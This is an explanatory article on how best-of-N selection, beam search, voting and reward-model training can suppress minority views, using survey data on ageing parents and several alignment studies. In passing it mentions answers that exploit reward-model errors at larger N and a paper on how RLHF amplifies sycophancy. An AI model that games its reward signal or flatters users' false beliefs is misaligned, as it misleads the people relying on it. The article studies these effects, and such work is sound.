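# Whose preferences are lost when search keeps only the highest-scoring answers

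## How a search picks an answer, and what it means to represent many views

A language model is a program that takes a text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each answer that could follow it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Many systems built on language models generate several answers to the same prompt, score each one with a second program called a reward model, and keep only the one with the highest score. This raises the average quality of the answers, at least as the reward model measures it. It also discards most of what the language model wrote, and on a question where people disagree, the discarded answers may contain views that many of them hold. Researchers disagree about whose views are lost and whether discarding answers is the cause.

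Different candidates arise because the model writes by chance. It produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the standard formula, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out, the probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the tokens before it:

$$P(x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

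The system usually draws each token at random according to these probabilities, so the same prompt gives different answers on different runs. If "Yes" has a probability of 0.7 as the opening word, about seven runs in ten will start with "Yes", and their answers will favor one side from the first word.

### Best-of-N and beam search

One question that divides people is whether it is generally a good idea for older people to share a home with their grown children. Interviewers for the General Social Survey, a survey of adults in the United States, have asked it since 1973. In 2022, 642 respondents answered "a good idea" to this item, catalogued as *aged*, while 281 answered "a bad idea" and 251 answered "depends". Excluding the few who gave no opinion, those are 55, 24 and 21 per cent of respondents (unweighted).

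Suppose a system answers the question by best-of-N with N set to four. The language model writes four answers. The first says children should take their parents in, because the parents once did as much for them. The second also says yes, but on grounds of cost. The third says no, because the arrangement strains marriages and careers. The fourth says it depends on health, money and how well everyone gets on. The reward model scores them 1.9, 1.4, 0.8 and 1.7, so the system returns the first answer and the user never sees the others. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) describes the trade-off in choosing N: more candidates raise the expected score but take more computing. The selection rule ignores the margin between scores, so the fourth answer, which lost by 0.2, would have been discarded even if it had lost by only 0.002.

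Beam search makes its choices earlier, on unfinished answers. *Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) describes the version now common in mathematical reasoning. The search holds K partial answers. The language model writes M possible next steps for each, a scorer rates all K × M extended versions, and the top K survive to the next round. With K = 2 and M = 3, the search on ageing parents might hold two opening sentences, one saying that children owe their parents care and one saying that it depends on the family. It may already have dropped an opening that said no. Each remaining opening gets three possible second sentences. If the two best of the six drafts both continue the first opening, the search drops "it depends" after two sentences and cannot return to it, however good the finished answer might have been.

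The scorer in beam search is often a process reward model, which rates an answer step by step. Park and colleagues note that people often read its score as the probability that continuing from this point will end well, for instance by correctly solving a mathematics problem. A question about ageing parents has no correct solution, so ending well has to mean something like reaching an answer people would prefer. *From Outcomes to Processes* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to dialogue and summarisation, where the usual scorers, trained on complete answers, are less reliable on fragments. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search* (2025), a reward model prunes the tree of drafts one block of text at a time, and a block can be longer than a sentence.

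### Where the scores come from

Nobody writes down the score of an essay on ageing parents. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and fit a reward model to many such choices. The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a person prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

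$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of one half. Inverting the formula gives the score gap from people's choices, as the natural logarithm of the odds. Suppose 100 people compare the "good idea" answer with the "bad idea" answer and 60 prefer the former. The odds are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5, and the gap is ln 1.5 = 0.405. A split of 90 to 10 gives a gap of 2.197, and a split of 51 to 49 gives 0.040. In practice, developers alter a language model to output a single number, then adjust it until the gaps it produces make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Only the gaps matter because, as Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves all the predicted choices unchanged.

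So the size of the gap between the scores reflects some of the disagreement. Best-of-N discards this information because picking the maximum uses only the order of the scores. Between those two answers, the one with 51 supporters in 100 wins every time, just as one with 90 would.

A 60–40 split could come from 100 people who all lean slightly the same way and waver, or from 60 people firmly on one side and 40 firmly on the other. The gap is 0.405 in both cases. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, observe that the standard method assumes the first case, treating annotators as interchangeable and their conflicts as noise around a shared truth. Where the conflict is real, fitting a reward model amounts to holding a vote. According to the paper, given unlimited comparisons and full freedom to set each score, Bradley–Terry fitting ranks answers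 by the Borda count, which is the average probability that a person prefers the answer to a randomly drawn alternative.

The survey figures illustrate this effect if we assume (the survey did not ask) that everyone who chose "good idea" or "bad idea" has "depends" as second choice, and that those who chose "depends" divide evenly between the other two. "Depends" is then preferred to a random alternative 60.7 per cent of the time, "good idea" 60.0 per cent and "bad idea" 29.3 per cent. "Depends" ranks first even though the fewest people put it first and 55 per cent prefer "good idea" to it in a direct comparison. The margin is tiny, and other second choices would reverse it. But Halpern and colleagues also report that many developers reduce each comparison to its majority verdict before fitting, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head contests they win. "Good idea" wins both of its contests,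 so it ranks first under that rule. The user can therefore get a different answer from the same opinions, depending on a step in data preparation that few users have heard of. Another difficulty is that real reward models extrapolate from a sparse set of comparisons, made by a small group of annotators, to prompts and people that the data never covered.

### Three kinds of pluralism

We need to know what representing people well would mean before we can say that such a system represents them badly. Most current work takes its definitions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI serve people with differing values rather than one average person, and the paper distinguishes three forms of it.

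Overton pluralism means presenting the range of reasonable views in a single answer. The name comes from the "Overton window", the political term for ideas the public finds acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues count a view as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if large parts of the population would agree with it. An Overton-pluralistic answer about ageing parents would explain why some people think sharing a home is a good idea, why others disagree, and what the decision might depend on. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the range of views badly could create false balance.

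Under steerable pluralism, the model can answer faithfully from a viewpoint that the user requests. If someone who believes that duty to parents comes first asks for advice on that basis, the whole answer should be based on that duty, and the model should not merely change its tone or return to a neutral survey of options. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, warn that a model may respond to the name of a group with a stereotype of it.

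Under distributional pluralism, a model's answers over repeated samples should match the spread of views in a population. To match American adults in 2022, the model would answer "good idea" in about 55 of every 100 runs, "bad idea" in 24 and "depends" in 21. These aims can conflict. A model that gives the same balanced overview on every run does well by the Overton standard but fails the distributional one, because all its answers are of one kind.

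Matching a population's views also requires choosing which population and at what date. The Institute for Family Studies reports European survey figures in which 93 per cent of respondents in Georgia and 16 per cent in the Netherlands agreed that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents. In the United States, Pew Research Center (2023) found that 66 per cent of adults assign grown children a great deal or a fair amount of responsibility for such care, though the question was worded differently. In 1973, 58 per cent of Americans with an opinion called sharing a home a bad idea, which is now a minority view. Some of the change may be an artefact, as NORC's *What is New About the 2024 GSS Release 3a* cautions that survey methods changed during the pandemic. Matching the overall population can also miss differences between groups within it. Wu and Bodhwani give the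 case of two equal groups, one 80 per cent in favour of an option and the other 20 per cent. A model that swaps the two groups' opinions still matches the overall 50–50 split exactly.

Researchers have studied Overton pluralism less often than the other two aims. Wu and Bodhwani found 29 papers that stated both an aim and a real human population to measure it against. Sorting these papers by aim and population gave 38 entries: 18 for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerable pluralism and 4 for Overton pluralism.

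### Three meanings of "minority answer"

Much of the argument about search and diversity turns on the word "minority", which people use for quite separate things.

| What "minority" refers to | How to measure it | On the question of ageing parents |
|---|---|---|
| Few people hold the view | A survey of a named population | "A bad idea": 24 per cent of Americans with an opinion in 2022 |
| The model rarely writes the answer | Many samples, before any selection | Say, an argument from religious duty in 2 samples of 100 |
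| The reward model scores the answer low | Scores of candidates to the same prompt | The flat "no" that scored 0.8 in the best-of-four example |

How many people support an answer can differ from how often the model writes it and how highly it scores. "Depends" has the fewest supporters of the three survey answers, yet a cautious chatbot might write it on most runs, and it came first in the Borda calculation. Conversely, the Georgian majority's view of filial duty could be rare in the output of a model trained mainly on English text. The distinction matters because the remedies differ. If the model rarely writes an answer, drawing more candidates makes it more likely to appear. An answer that turns up in 2 samples of 100 has about an 8 per cent chance of being among four candidates and a 73 per cent chance of being among 64. If the reward model scores the answer low, drawing more candidates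 mostly adds competitors.

### Where selection happens

Using best-of-N when answering does not change the language model. Lambert notes that related techniques are common in the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which use extra computing on each query. A statistical review with the same title as Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), describes this use of best-of-N as moving alignment from training to answering, and warns that a larger N makes it easier to find answers that exploit the reward model's mistakes.

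Developers use the same scores to filter training data. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, a model writes perhaps 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developers train the model further on the highest-ranked answers. They can keep the best answer to each prompt or the best answers overall. In Lambert's example of five prompts with four answers each, taking the top five overall keeps two answers to one prompt and none to another. Bradley–Terry fitting compares answers to the same prompt, so the pairwise data don't determine how scores for one prompt compare with scores for another. Selecting the best answers overall could therefore remove a whole topic from the training set, even if no annotator gave a reason to remove it.

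Reward models also operate inside reinforcement learning, where, as *RewardBench 2* (2025) explains, their scores on a model's answers steer the updates to that model. A penalty usually holds the new model near the reference model, the one that wrote the answers before selection. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure in nats of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Halpern and colleagues give the ideal result of such training:

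$$\pi^{\star}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The new probability of an answer is proportional to how often the reference model wrote it, multiplied by a factor that grows with its score. β sets how strongly training favours high-scoring answers. Suppose the reference model says "bad idea" on 20 runs of 100 and "good idea" on 80, and annotators prefer the "bad idea" answer 60 to 40. The share of "bad idea" answers rises to 27 per cent with β at 1, and to 65 per cent with β at 5. The formula does not include the number of people who hold the view, which can affect the result only through the training text or the annotators' choices.

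Filtering and reinforcement learning therefore change the model itself. If a later user samples from it and finds little variety, an earlier selection may be the cause, even though no search has yet taken place. This complicates the first dispute, over how much of the observed narrowness comes from picking the top answer and how much was already there. People also disagree about whether the narrowness is harmful. A narrower set of answers to an arithmetic problem may simply be more accurate, and some would extend that defence to advice and opinion. Others want the search to reserve places for different kinds of answer, but they have to show that the answers it saves correspond to views people hold, because variety alone does not guarantee this. The underlying disagreement is about fairness, and no measurement will settle whether the 24 per cent who think sharing a home is a bad idea are owed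 24 per cent of the answers, a paragraph in every answer, or just a faithful answer when they ask for it.

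## The case that selecting by one score removes minority answers

In the usual argument that selection removes minority answers, developers first pool the choices of raters who disagree into one score, and the system then returns the highest-scoring answer. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, write that disagreement "collapses into the majority signal" under current methods. Shapira, Xiong and Singh, in *Multi-Objective and Pluralist Human Alignment of AI Models*, a research summary from Carnegie Mellon University, call the single reward model a "majoritarian compromise" and say that later optimisation concentrates a model's behaviour around it. Both works are mainly about training. The arithmetic is easier to follow for best-of-N, because the language model stays fixed and only the choice among its answers changes.

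### How a small gap becomes near-certainty

Pooling alone does little visible harm, because the lead of 0.405 that a 60–40 split produces still shows how many raters disagreed. But it affects which answers start out behind. Idealised fitting ranks answers by Borda count, which the social-choice survey by Halpern and colleagues says favours an answer nobody much minds over one with strong supporters and strong opponents. A firmly held minority position often has both.

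Taking the maximum does the damage. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive exactly how often best-of-N returns each answer. Take an answer y, and assume that no two different answers have the same score. Let F(y) be the probability that the reference model writes an answer scoring no higher than y, and F(y⁻) the probability that it writes one scoring strictly lower. The system draws N candidates independently. The winner scores no higher than y only if all N candidates do, which has probability F(y)^N. By the same reasoning, the winner scores strictly lower than y with probability F(y⁻)^N. Subtracting leaves the cases in which the winner is y itself:

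$$\pi_N(y) = F(y)^N - F(y^-)^N$$

The calculations that follow are illustrations with invented scores. Suppose the reference model outputs "bad idea" on 20 runs in 100 and "good idea" on the other 80, and the reward model always scores "bad idea" lower. For "bad idea", F(y) is 0.2 and F(y⁻) is zero, so its share of the returned answers is 0.2^N, regardless of how much lower it scores. That is 4 per cent with two candidates, 0.16 per cent with four, and about 3 in a million with eight.

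Even a model that matched public opinion perfectly would stop matching it after selection. Suppose the model gives the three survey answers in their 2022 proportions (55 per cent "good idea", 24 per cent "bad idea" and 21 per cent "depends"). If the reward model ranks "good idea" first and "bad idea" last, best-of-four returns "good idea" 95.9 per cent of the time, "depends" 3.8 per cent and "bad idea" 0.3 per cent. If "depends" ranks first instead, as it did in the Borda calculation, and "bad idea" is still last, the share of "depends" rises from 21 to 61 per cent. Selection therefore favours high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, however many people hold each view.

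Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a more general version. They were studying sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with a user's false belief, but their formula covers any trait an answer can have. Let g be 1 if the answer has the trait and 0 if it does not, and let U be the fraction of the reference model's answers that score no higher than this one. Best-of-N changes the frequency of the trait by

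$$N \cdot \mathrm{Cov}\left(g,\; U^{N-1}\right)$$

where the covariance is taken over the reference model's answers. In the 20 per cent example, imagine many differently worded answers on each side, with the "bad idea" answers filling the bottom fifth of the ranking. At N = 4 the covariance is −0.0496 and the change is −0.1984, which leaves 0.0016, the same 0.16 per cent as before.

Because of the exponent, a group's average score is a poor guide to how often its answers are selected. At N = 64, an answer at the 90th percentile of the ranking has about a thousandth of the weight of an answer at the very top, so a view whose answers are consistently good but never outstanding could almost disappear. Shapira and colleagues also observe that optimisation can amplify a bias in the scores but cannot create one. If a view loses out, the cause must be how the reward model scores it, which depends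 on the raters' choices and what the reward model learned from them.

### What happens when scores are noisy

No real reward model scores every "bad idea" answer below every "good idea" answer. Scores also depend on length, tone and other features, so answers that express the same view get a range of scores. "Noise" here means this spread among different texts; a reward model normally gives the same text the same score each time.

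In this example, the split is still 20–80, and "bad idea" answers score 1 point lower on average. Each candidate's score is its side's average plus independent random noise. How much of the minority view survives depends on the distribution of that noise, and two standard choices, Gaussian (the bell curve) and Gumbel, give different results. Gumbel noise has a longer upper tail than Gaussian noise. The Bradley–Terry model implies Gumbel noise because the difference between two independent Gumbel draws follows the logistic curve.

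| Candidates (N) | "Bad idea" always ranks lower | Gaussian noise, standard deviation 1 | Gumbel noise, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| 16 | effectively 0 | 3.2% | 8.8% |
| 64 | effectively 0 | 1.7% | 8.5% |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 8.4% |

The last entry follows from a result that Li (2026), in *Verifier Noise Is a Temperature*, states for Gumbel noise of scale b. As N grows, the returned answer follows the reference model's distribution with each answer reweighted by e^(f/b), where f is the answer's score without the noise. With b = 1 and a gap of 1, the minority share settles at

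$$\frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\,e} \approx 0.084$$

This has the same form as the formula for training with a KL penalty, with β equal to 1/b.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains why the tail of the noise distribution matters so much. The paper studies correct and incorrect answers, but the reasoning carries over to two groups of views. A candidate from the lower-scoring group needs one more point of noise to reach the same score as a candidate from the other group. Under Gaussian noise, each extra point is harder to get the higher the score already is, so the very highest scores come almost entirely from the favoured group. But Gui and colleagues prove that the minority share shrinks more slowly than any power of N, and in the table it is still 1.7 per cent at 64 candidates. When the noise has an exponential tail, as Gumbel noise does, each extra point reduces the probability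 by the same factor, and the share levels off. With some heavier-tailed distributions, an extra point barely changes the probability near the top, so the winner is mostly lucky and the minority share eventually returns to 20 per cent.

A reward model erratic enough to choose more or less at random would preserve minority answers, but selection would then no longer improve quality. There is also little sign that reward models are that erratic. In real pools of answers to mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tasks, Gui and colleagues found few cases where drawing more candidates eventually lowered accuracy, all in code generation. A program can check answers to those tasks but not opinions, so scores for opinions could behave differently.

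How far the share falls also depends on the size of the gap relative to the noise. With the 0.405 lead from the 60–40 split and Gumbel noise of scale 1, the 20 per cent view would keep a 14.3 per cent share however many candidates the system drew. With noise a tenth as large, it would keep 0.43 per cent. A modest disagreement therefore turns into near-certainty only if the reward model scores answers on the same side very similarly. This is probably the weakest step in the argument as people usually state it, because we can't infer the noise from the size of the majority.

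The two sides could also differ in how widely their scores vary. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a contest between the top scorers of two groups. If both groups have Gaussian scores, the one with the wider spread wins almost every time once N is large enough, even if its average is lower. Their rough estimate of the number of candidates at which the two top scores draw level is

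$$n^{\star} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_1 - \mu_2)^2}{2(\sigma_1 - \sigma_2)^2}\right)$$

where the μs are the groups' average scores and the σs their standard deviations. With averages 1 point apart, this gives about 7 candidates if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and about 270,000 if they differ by 0.2. The estimate ignores the sizes of the groups, so a 20 per cent view would need more. Still, a minority view that produces both dreadful and brilliant answers could gain from a long search, whereas a view with uniformly passable answers would not.

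### Why limiting KL divergence does not protect a group

Someone might reply that developers already limit a model's KL divergence from the reference model. For best-of-N, that divergence has a simple upper bound:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_N \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\right) \le \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

The bound is 0.64 nats for four candidates and 3.17 nats for 64. Earlier papers treated it as the exact divergence, but Beirami and colleagues disproved that with a model that has only two answers, each with probability one half. In that example, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the bound keeps growing with the number of candidates. The bound is nearly exact when the number of candidates is moderate and every possible answer is improbable, which is usually the case for answers of more than a few words.

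A limit of this kind can be met even when a substantial view disappears. If a system never gives the 20 per cent view and otherwise keeps the reference model's proportions, each remaining answer becomes 1/0.8, or 1.25, times as likely. The KL divergence is then the logarithm of 1.25, or 0.22 nats, which is about a third of the bound for best-of-four.

Removing a view adds little to the KL divergence because the measure averages over the answers that the new system gives, and the missing view is no longer among them. Its removal counts only through the slightly higher probabilities of everything else. For a view with share p, complete removal adds −log(1 − p), which is 0.05 nats for a 5 per cent view and 0.01 nats for a 1 per cent view. The smallest groups' views are therefore the easiest to remove under a KL limit. The divergence in the opposite direction, from the old distribution to the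 new, would be infinite if any view vanished, but neither the bound above nor the usual training penalty uses that direction.

KL divergence can also be the same whether a search removes a view or leaves its share of answers unchanged. Suppose the reward model scores only clarity, and that both sides write equally clearly. Best-of-four still changes the distribution over individual texts by about 0.64 nats, but "bad idea" answers remain at 20 per cent. If the reward model instead ranks every "bad idea" answer below the rest, the divergence is again about 0.64 nats, but their share falls to 0.16 per cent. To find out whether a view is still represented, a developer has to sample the final answers and count how many express it.

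### Voting instead of scoring

Some systems use no reward model. They draw several answers and return the most common one, a method called plurality voting or self-consistency. This also eliminates views that the model expresses less often. With the 20–80 split, "bad idea" needs at least three of five samples to win, which happens 5.8 per cent of the time. With 15 samples, it wins 0.4 per cent of the time.

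The vote favours whatever the model writes most often, regardless of quality. If a reward model always ranked the 20 per cent view first, best-of-five would return it 67 per cent of the time, compared with 5.8 per cent for the five-sample vote. People describe both methods as biased against minorities, but the vote tends to remove answers the model rarely writes, while best-of-five tends to remove answers the reward model scores low.

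Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, call the limit on voting the "modal ceiling". As the number of samples grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer. They measured this effect on recorded answers to mathematics problems. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had attempted each of 500 competition problems 256 times. At least one attempt was correct for 88 per cent of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45 per cent and had stopped improving by about 64 attempts. On grade-school problems, with a larger Llama model and 10,000 attempts each, at least one attempt was correct for 100 per cent of the problems and the vote was right for 87 per cent. Where the most common answer was wrong, more sampling made the vote more likely to be wrong.

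A question about ageing parents has no correct answer, but the vote still keeps the user from seeing some of what the model writes. A view that the model gives 20 per cent of the time will almost certainly appear among 64 samples, and the vote will almost never return it. The winning answer does not need majority support. In the competition problems, the correct answer made up more than half of the attempts for only 20 per cent of problems. In the other problems that the vote got right, the correct answer won because the wrong ones were scattered. An opinion that the model gives on 30 runs in 100 could win every large vote in the same way, if the other 70 runs split among enough rival positions.

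The modal ceiling does not apply directly to best-of-N with a reward model because, as Bay and Yearick note, that method depends on how well the scorer ranks answers. A perfect checker would find the correct answer whenever it was among the samples, while a scorer that favoured common answers would do no better than a vote. Their measurements are good evidence about voting but little evidence about reward models.

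*Majority of the Bests* (2025) combines the two methods. Because best-of-N with an imperfect reward model gives an unpredictable result, it estimates how often each final answer would win if the selection were run many times, and returns the most frequent winner. This improved accuracy in most of the 30 test settings. The method is intended for problems with a definite final answer, and on matters of opinion it would remove the protection that noise gives minority answers. In the Gumbel example, "bad idea" wins 8.4 per cent of long searches but is hardly ever the most frequent winner, so its share would fall to almost nothing.

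### What the argument assumes

The argument holds only if the reward model consistently ranks the same side higher. If it ranks the 20 per cent view last on half of all prompts and first on the other half, best-of-four returns that view 0.16 per cent of the time on the first half and 59 per cent on the second, an average of 29.6 per cent. The answers to each prompt are lopsided, but the view appears more often overall than its original 20 per cent. Researchers have to measure whether real reward models consistently favour particular opinions, cultures or dialects, because this cannot be derived from the formulas.

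The calculation also assumes that the system returns one answer and that each candidate takes one side. It doesn't apply to an interface that shows several answers side by side. And if every candidate explains why people disagree about sharing a home, choosing the best-written one need not remove anyone's position.

When the system does return a single one-sided answer, the loss can extend beyond minorities. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to prompts drawn from local online discussion. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which people can reasonably give as 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. For each prompt, three participants marked each of three answers as acceptable or unacceptable, without having to choose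 between them. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more participants. Picking a single winner for those prompts would have discarded an answer that most of the raters accepted.

The figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65 per cent of all the answers they judged. If they had accepted answers independently at that rate, with no cultural pattern behind their choices, about 80 per cent of prompts would still have had two or more majority-approved answers. The study shows that a single-winner rule discards acceptable answers, which matters if users would have liked to see them. It is weak evidence that the discarded answers were specific to particular communities. Chua and colleagues also collected only ratings and did not train a reward model or run a search.

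Finally, the argument assumes that the user has not asked for a particular viewpoint. Asking for the case against sharing a home changes what the language model writes, and ought to change which answers the reward model scores highest. If "bad idea" answers then make up 95 per cent of the candidates and score highest, selection helps the user get one. But a reward model could give the request too little weight. If it still ranked the requested view last, best-of-four would return that view 81 per cent of the time and best-of-16 only 44 per cent, so the system would do what the user asked less often as it used more computing.

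## The case that narrower answers are harmless or better

Someone can accept the arithmetic of best-of-N and still deny that the method harms anyone. Defenders of narrower output question two assumptions behind the calculations, that each candidate answer takes one side and that every lost answer is a loss, however bad it was. Another defence is that variety is unfair because it gives people who ask the same question different advice.

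### One answer can hold several views

A chatbot that gives the same balanced overview every time shows little variety, but everyone who asks will read about every position. Sorensen and colleagues thought that training on human preferences might steer models towards Overton pluralism if users prefer such answers, though they wanted more research on this.

Much of the evidence comes from Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), who compared two small models from Meta in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. Llama 2 is a base model that has only learned to continue text, and Llama 2 Chat is a version that Meta trained further to be a helpful assistant. Each model responded five times to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended requests, such as requests for advice. On the controversial questions, two of the chat model's answers shared an average of 36 per cent of their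 distinct word stems, compared with 17 per cent for the base model. The chat model's answers therefore varied less, but they were also about eleven times as long.

The chat answers' extra length could have been padding, so Lake and colleagues had GPT-4 rate how fully a chat answer covered the information in each base answer, and how helpful the base answer was. The base answers with the most material missing from the chat answers were mostly unhelpful; one was a block of machine-readable data. GPT-4 also sorted the answers to the controversial questions into "yes", "no", "both" and "other". The base model mostly answered yes or no, whereas the chat model gave far more "both" answers and was more consistent from run to run. Lake and colleagues concluded that the variety once spread across separate answers now appeared within single answers. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered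 Large Language Models* (2026) repeats their point that longer chat answers usually include a few perspectives.

The test of what went missing is circular, because GPT-4 decided what was helpful and OpenAI had trained it on human preferences too. If that training made GPT-4 rate unusual views as unhelpful, the analysis would count their loss as the removal of unhelpful content. The label "both" is also crude, because presenting two sides is hardly an improvement on some questions, such as the one about dinosaurs on Noah's Ark. Longer answers are not always more alike, either. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers were even more alike than Llama 2 Chat's but about a quarter as long. Lake and colleagues warn that they tested small models in English and did not look for views missing from the base model. They also compared two models, so their results concern training, not search.

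### How many views current models cover

A better test is to ask people whether an answer represents their own view. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* with 1,208 participants, chosen to resemble the United States population, and 60 questions, such as whether children should look after their parents in old age. For each of three questions, participants wrote a short opinion, rated eight models' answers from 1 to 5 for how well they represented that opinion, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as a viewpoint. An answer counted as covering a viewpoint if the group's average rating of it was at least 4.

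On average, an answer covered 39 per cent of the viewpoints on a question. Covering exactly one viewpoint per question would score 17 per cent, so a typical answer represents more than one view, as Lake and colleagues would expect, but misses most of them. On gun control, where the researchers found six viewpoints, seven of the eight models satisfied none of the groups. An even-handed summary can evidently mention a position without its holders feeling represented.

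The omissions did not fall mainly on small groups. The correlation between a group's size and its rating of the answers was only 0.25. When the researchers weighted viewpoints by their number of holders, seven of the eight models scored lower than they would have by satisfying only the largest group each time. This slightly helps the case for narrower answers, since it suggests that the shortfall does not come simply from favouring the majority. However, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) objects that existing measures of Overton pluralism do not examine which topics models leave out.

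When a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models' answers satisfied its holders, coverage rose to 69 per cent. This counts against the view that one answer is enough. But part of the increase is probably luck, because eight attempts are more likely than one to pass a threshold even if the answers are equally good. Eight drafts from a single model would also probably overlap more than these answers from different models.

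Newer models did not do clearly better. Poole-Dayan and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict people's ratings on the 15 political questions, and estimated coverage at 35 per cent for Grok 4, 33 per cent for GPT-5.1 and 19 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. The older o4-mini scored 36 per cent. All four models date from 2025, and the predictions had overestimated one earlier model's coverage by 10 percentage points.

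Covering the topics people raise is easier than covering their views. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) found that sets of book reviews by the best-performing model touched on 98 per cent of the topics in human reviews, but all the models covered a considerably smaller share of the human perspectives. The study pooled many reviews, so a single review would cover less.

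Defenders can reply that developers could fix the shortfall by writing better single answers. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for matching a list of reference views and for not repeating themselves. One model with 3 billion parameters averaged 16.6 on coverage by default, 27.2 when the prompt asked for many perspectives, and 46.7 after training, without being asked. The reference views were machine-written and reviewed by people, so a high score does not guarantee that real groups would feel represented. Still, the result shows that selecting by a single score can favour many-sided answers if the score measures coverage.

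### A balanced answer still has to choose

Even an answer that mentions every view has to put one first and divide the space among them. Sometimes it must also end in a decision. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 50 medical dilemmas, each with two defensible options. Each option served some of four values (the patient's autonomy, the patient's interests, avoiding harm, and justice) at the expense of others. In one dilemma, a doctor must either hold a psychiatric patient involuntarily or discharge them.

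On average, the models' answers included 86 per cent of the relevant values, with both sides counted equally. A second score, based on how many sentences discussed each side's values, averaged 0.61. Chandak and colleagues suggest that answers may give more space to the side they recommend, but an average over both sides doesn't show which side got more.

The recommendations hardly varied. When asked about each case ten times, 11 of the 12 models gave the same recommendation every time on at least half the cases. The 25 physicians who took the same cases were often divided. In 24 of the 50 cases, no more than 70 per cent of them chose the same option. The models were just as consistent on the cases that divided the physicians most. Even when they were not told to choose, the models recommended one option in about 99 per cent of responses. A patient may therefore read a fair account of both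 sides and still get the same recommendation as everyone else. The researchers did not use search, so the models' recommendations were already this narrow without it.

Search adds another problem, because the reward model might discard the balanced answer, as happened to "it depends" in the best-of-four example. Whether real reward models mark down hedged answers is an empirical question, but there is some reason to worry that they misread them. *PERSPECTRA* (Nie, Omoomi and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 language models recognise views in a text, which is different from covering views in their own answers. In one task, people and models had to say which side a passage of mixed arguments mostly supported. People were right 86 per cent of the time and the best model, GPT-4o, 76 per cent. All 12 models failed on 34 passages, 20 of which conceded a point to one side before arguing for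 the other. A reward model built on a similar language model could make the same mistake, though the study did not test any reward models, and newer models may read such passages better.

The models also struggled to count opinions. On the passages that every model miscounted, 72 per cent of the wrong answers were too high, often because the models counted rewordings of one opinion as separate opinions. Automated measures of coverage could therefore overstate how many views an answer contains.

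### Rare answers are often bad ones

Developers use selection to remove false, careless and dangerous answers, and a model's rarer answers include many of these. Suppose a chatbot nearly always warns against leaving a parent with advanced dementia alone with a gas stove, but in one run out of fifty says it is fine. Discarding that mistake silences nobody. Users want no variety in the answers to a mathematics problem, and there is some evidence that good answers to moral questions cluster together too. In Lake and colleagues' comparison, the average factual accuracy rating from GPT-4 on the controversial questions was 2.30 out of 5 for the base model and 4.26 for the less varied chat model.

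Preserving variety for its own sake could also make a model look more representative than it is. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a model can seem more pluralistic by adding views that nobody supports, so a count of views means little without evidence that people hold them. Some defenders of the pooled score go further and justify it on utilitarian grounds, as a guide to what satisfies people most overall.

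But an answer can be rare without being bad. Suppose that of 100 drafts, 90 give the usual answer competently, 7 contain serious errors and 3 make a competent case for a minority viewpoint. Deleting all ten unusual drafts removes every error, but so does deleting only the seven. Quality is therefore a reason to delete the other three only if the scorer can't distinguish them from the drafts with errors. A reward model might well fail at this, because its single score reflects both errors and matters of taste. A low score could mean that an answer is wrong or that most raters disagreed with it.

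Best-of-N also discards drafts that have nothing wrong with them. If all four drafts in that example were factually sound, the system could return one at random, and the average score would be 1.45 instead of the top draft's 1.9. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a rater would prefer the top draft to the random one about 61 per cent of the time, counting it as a tie when the random pick is the top draft. That is a real improvement for the average user, but on a question like this it mostly reflects which advice raters like. On a question about a drug dose, a gap of the same size might reflect a dangerous error, and choosing at random would be reckless. The argument from quality is therefore much weaker on matters of opinion than on questions where someone can check the answer.

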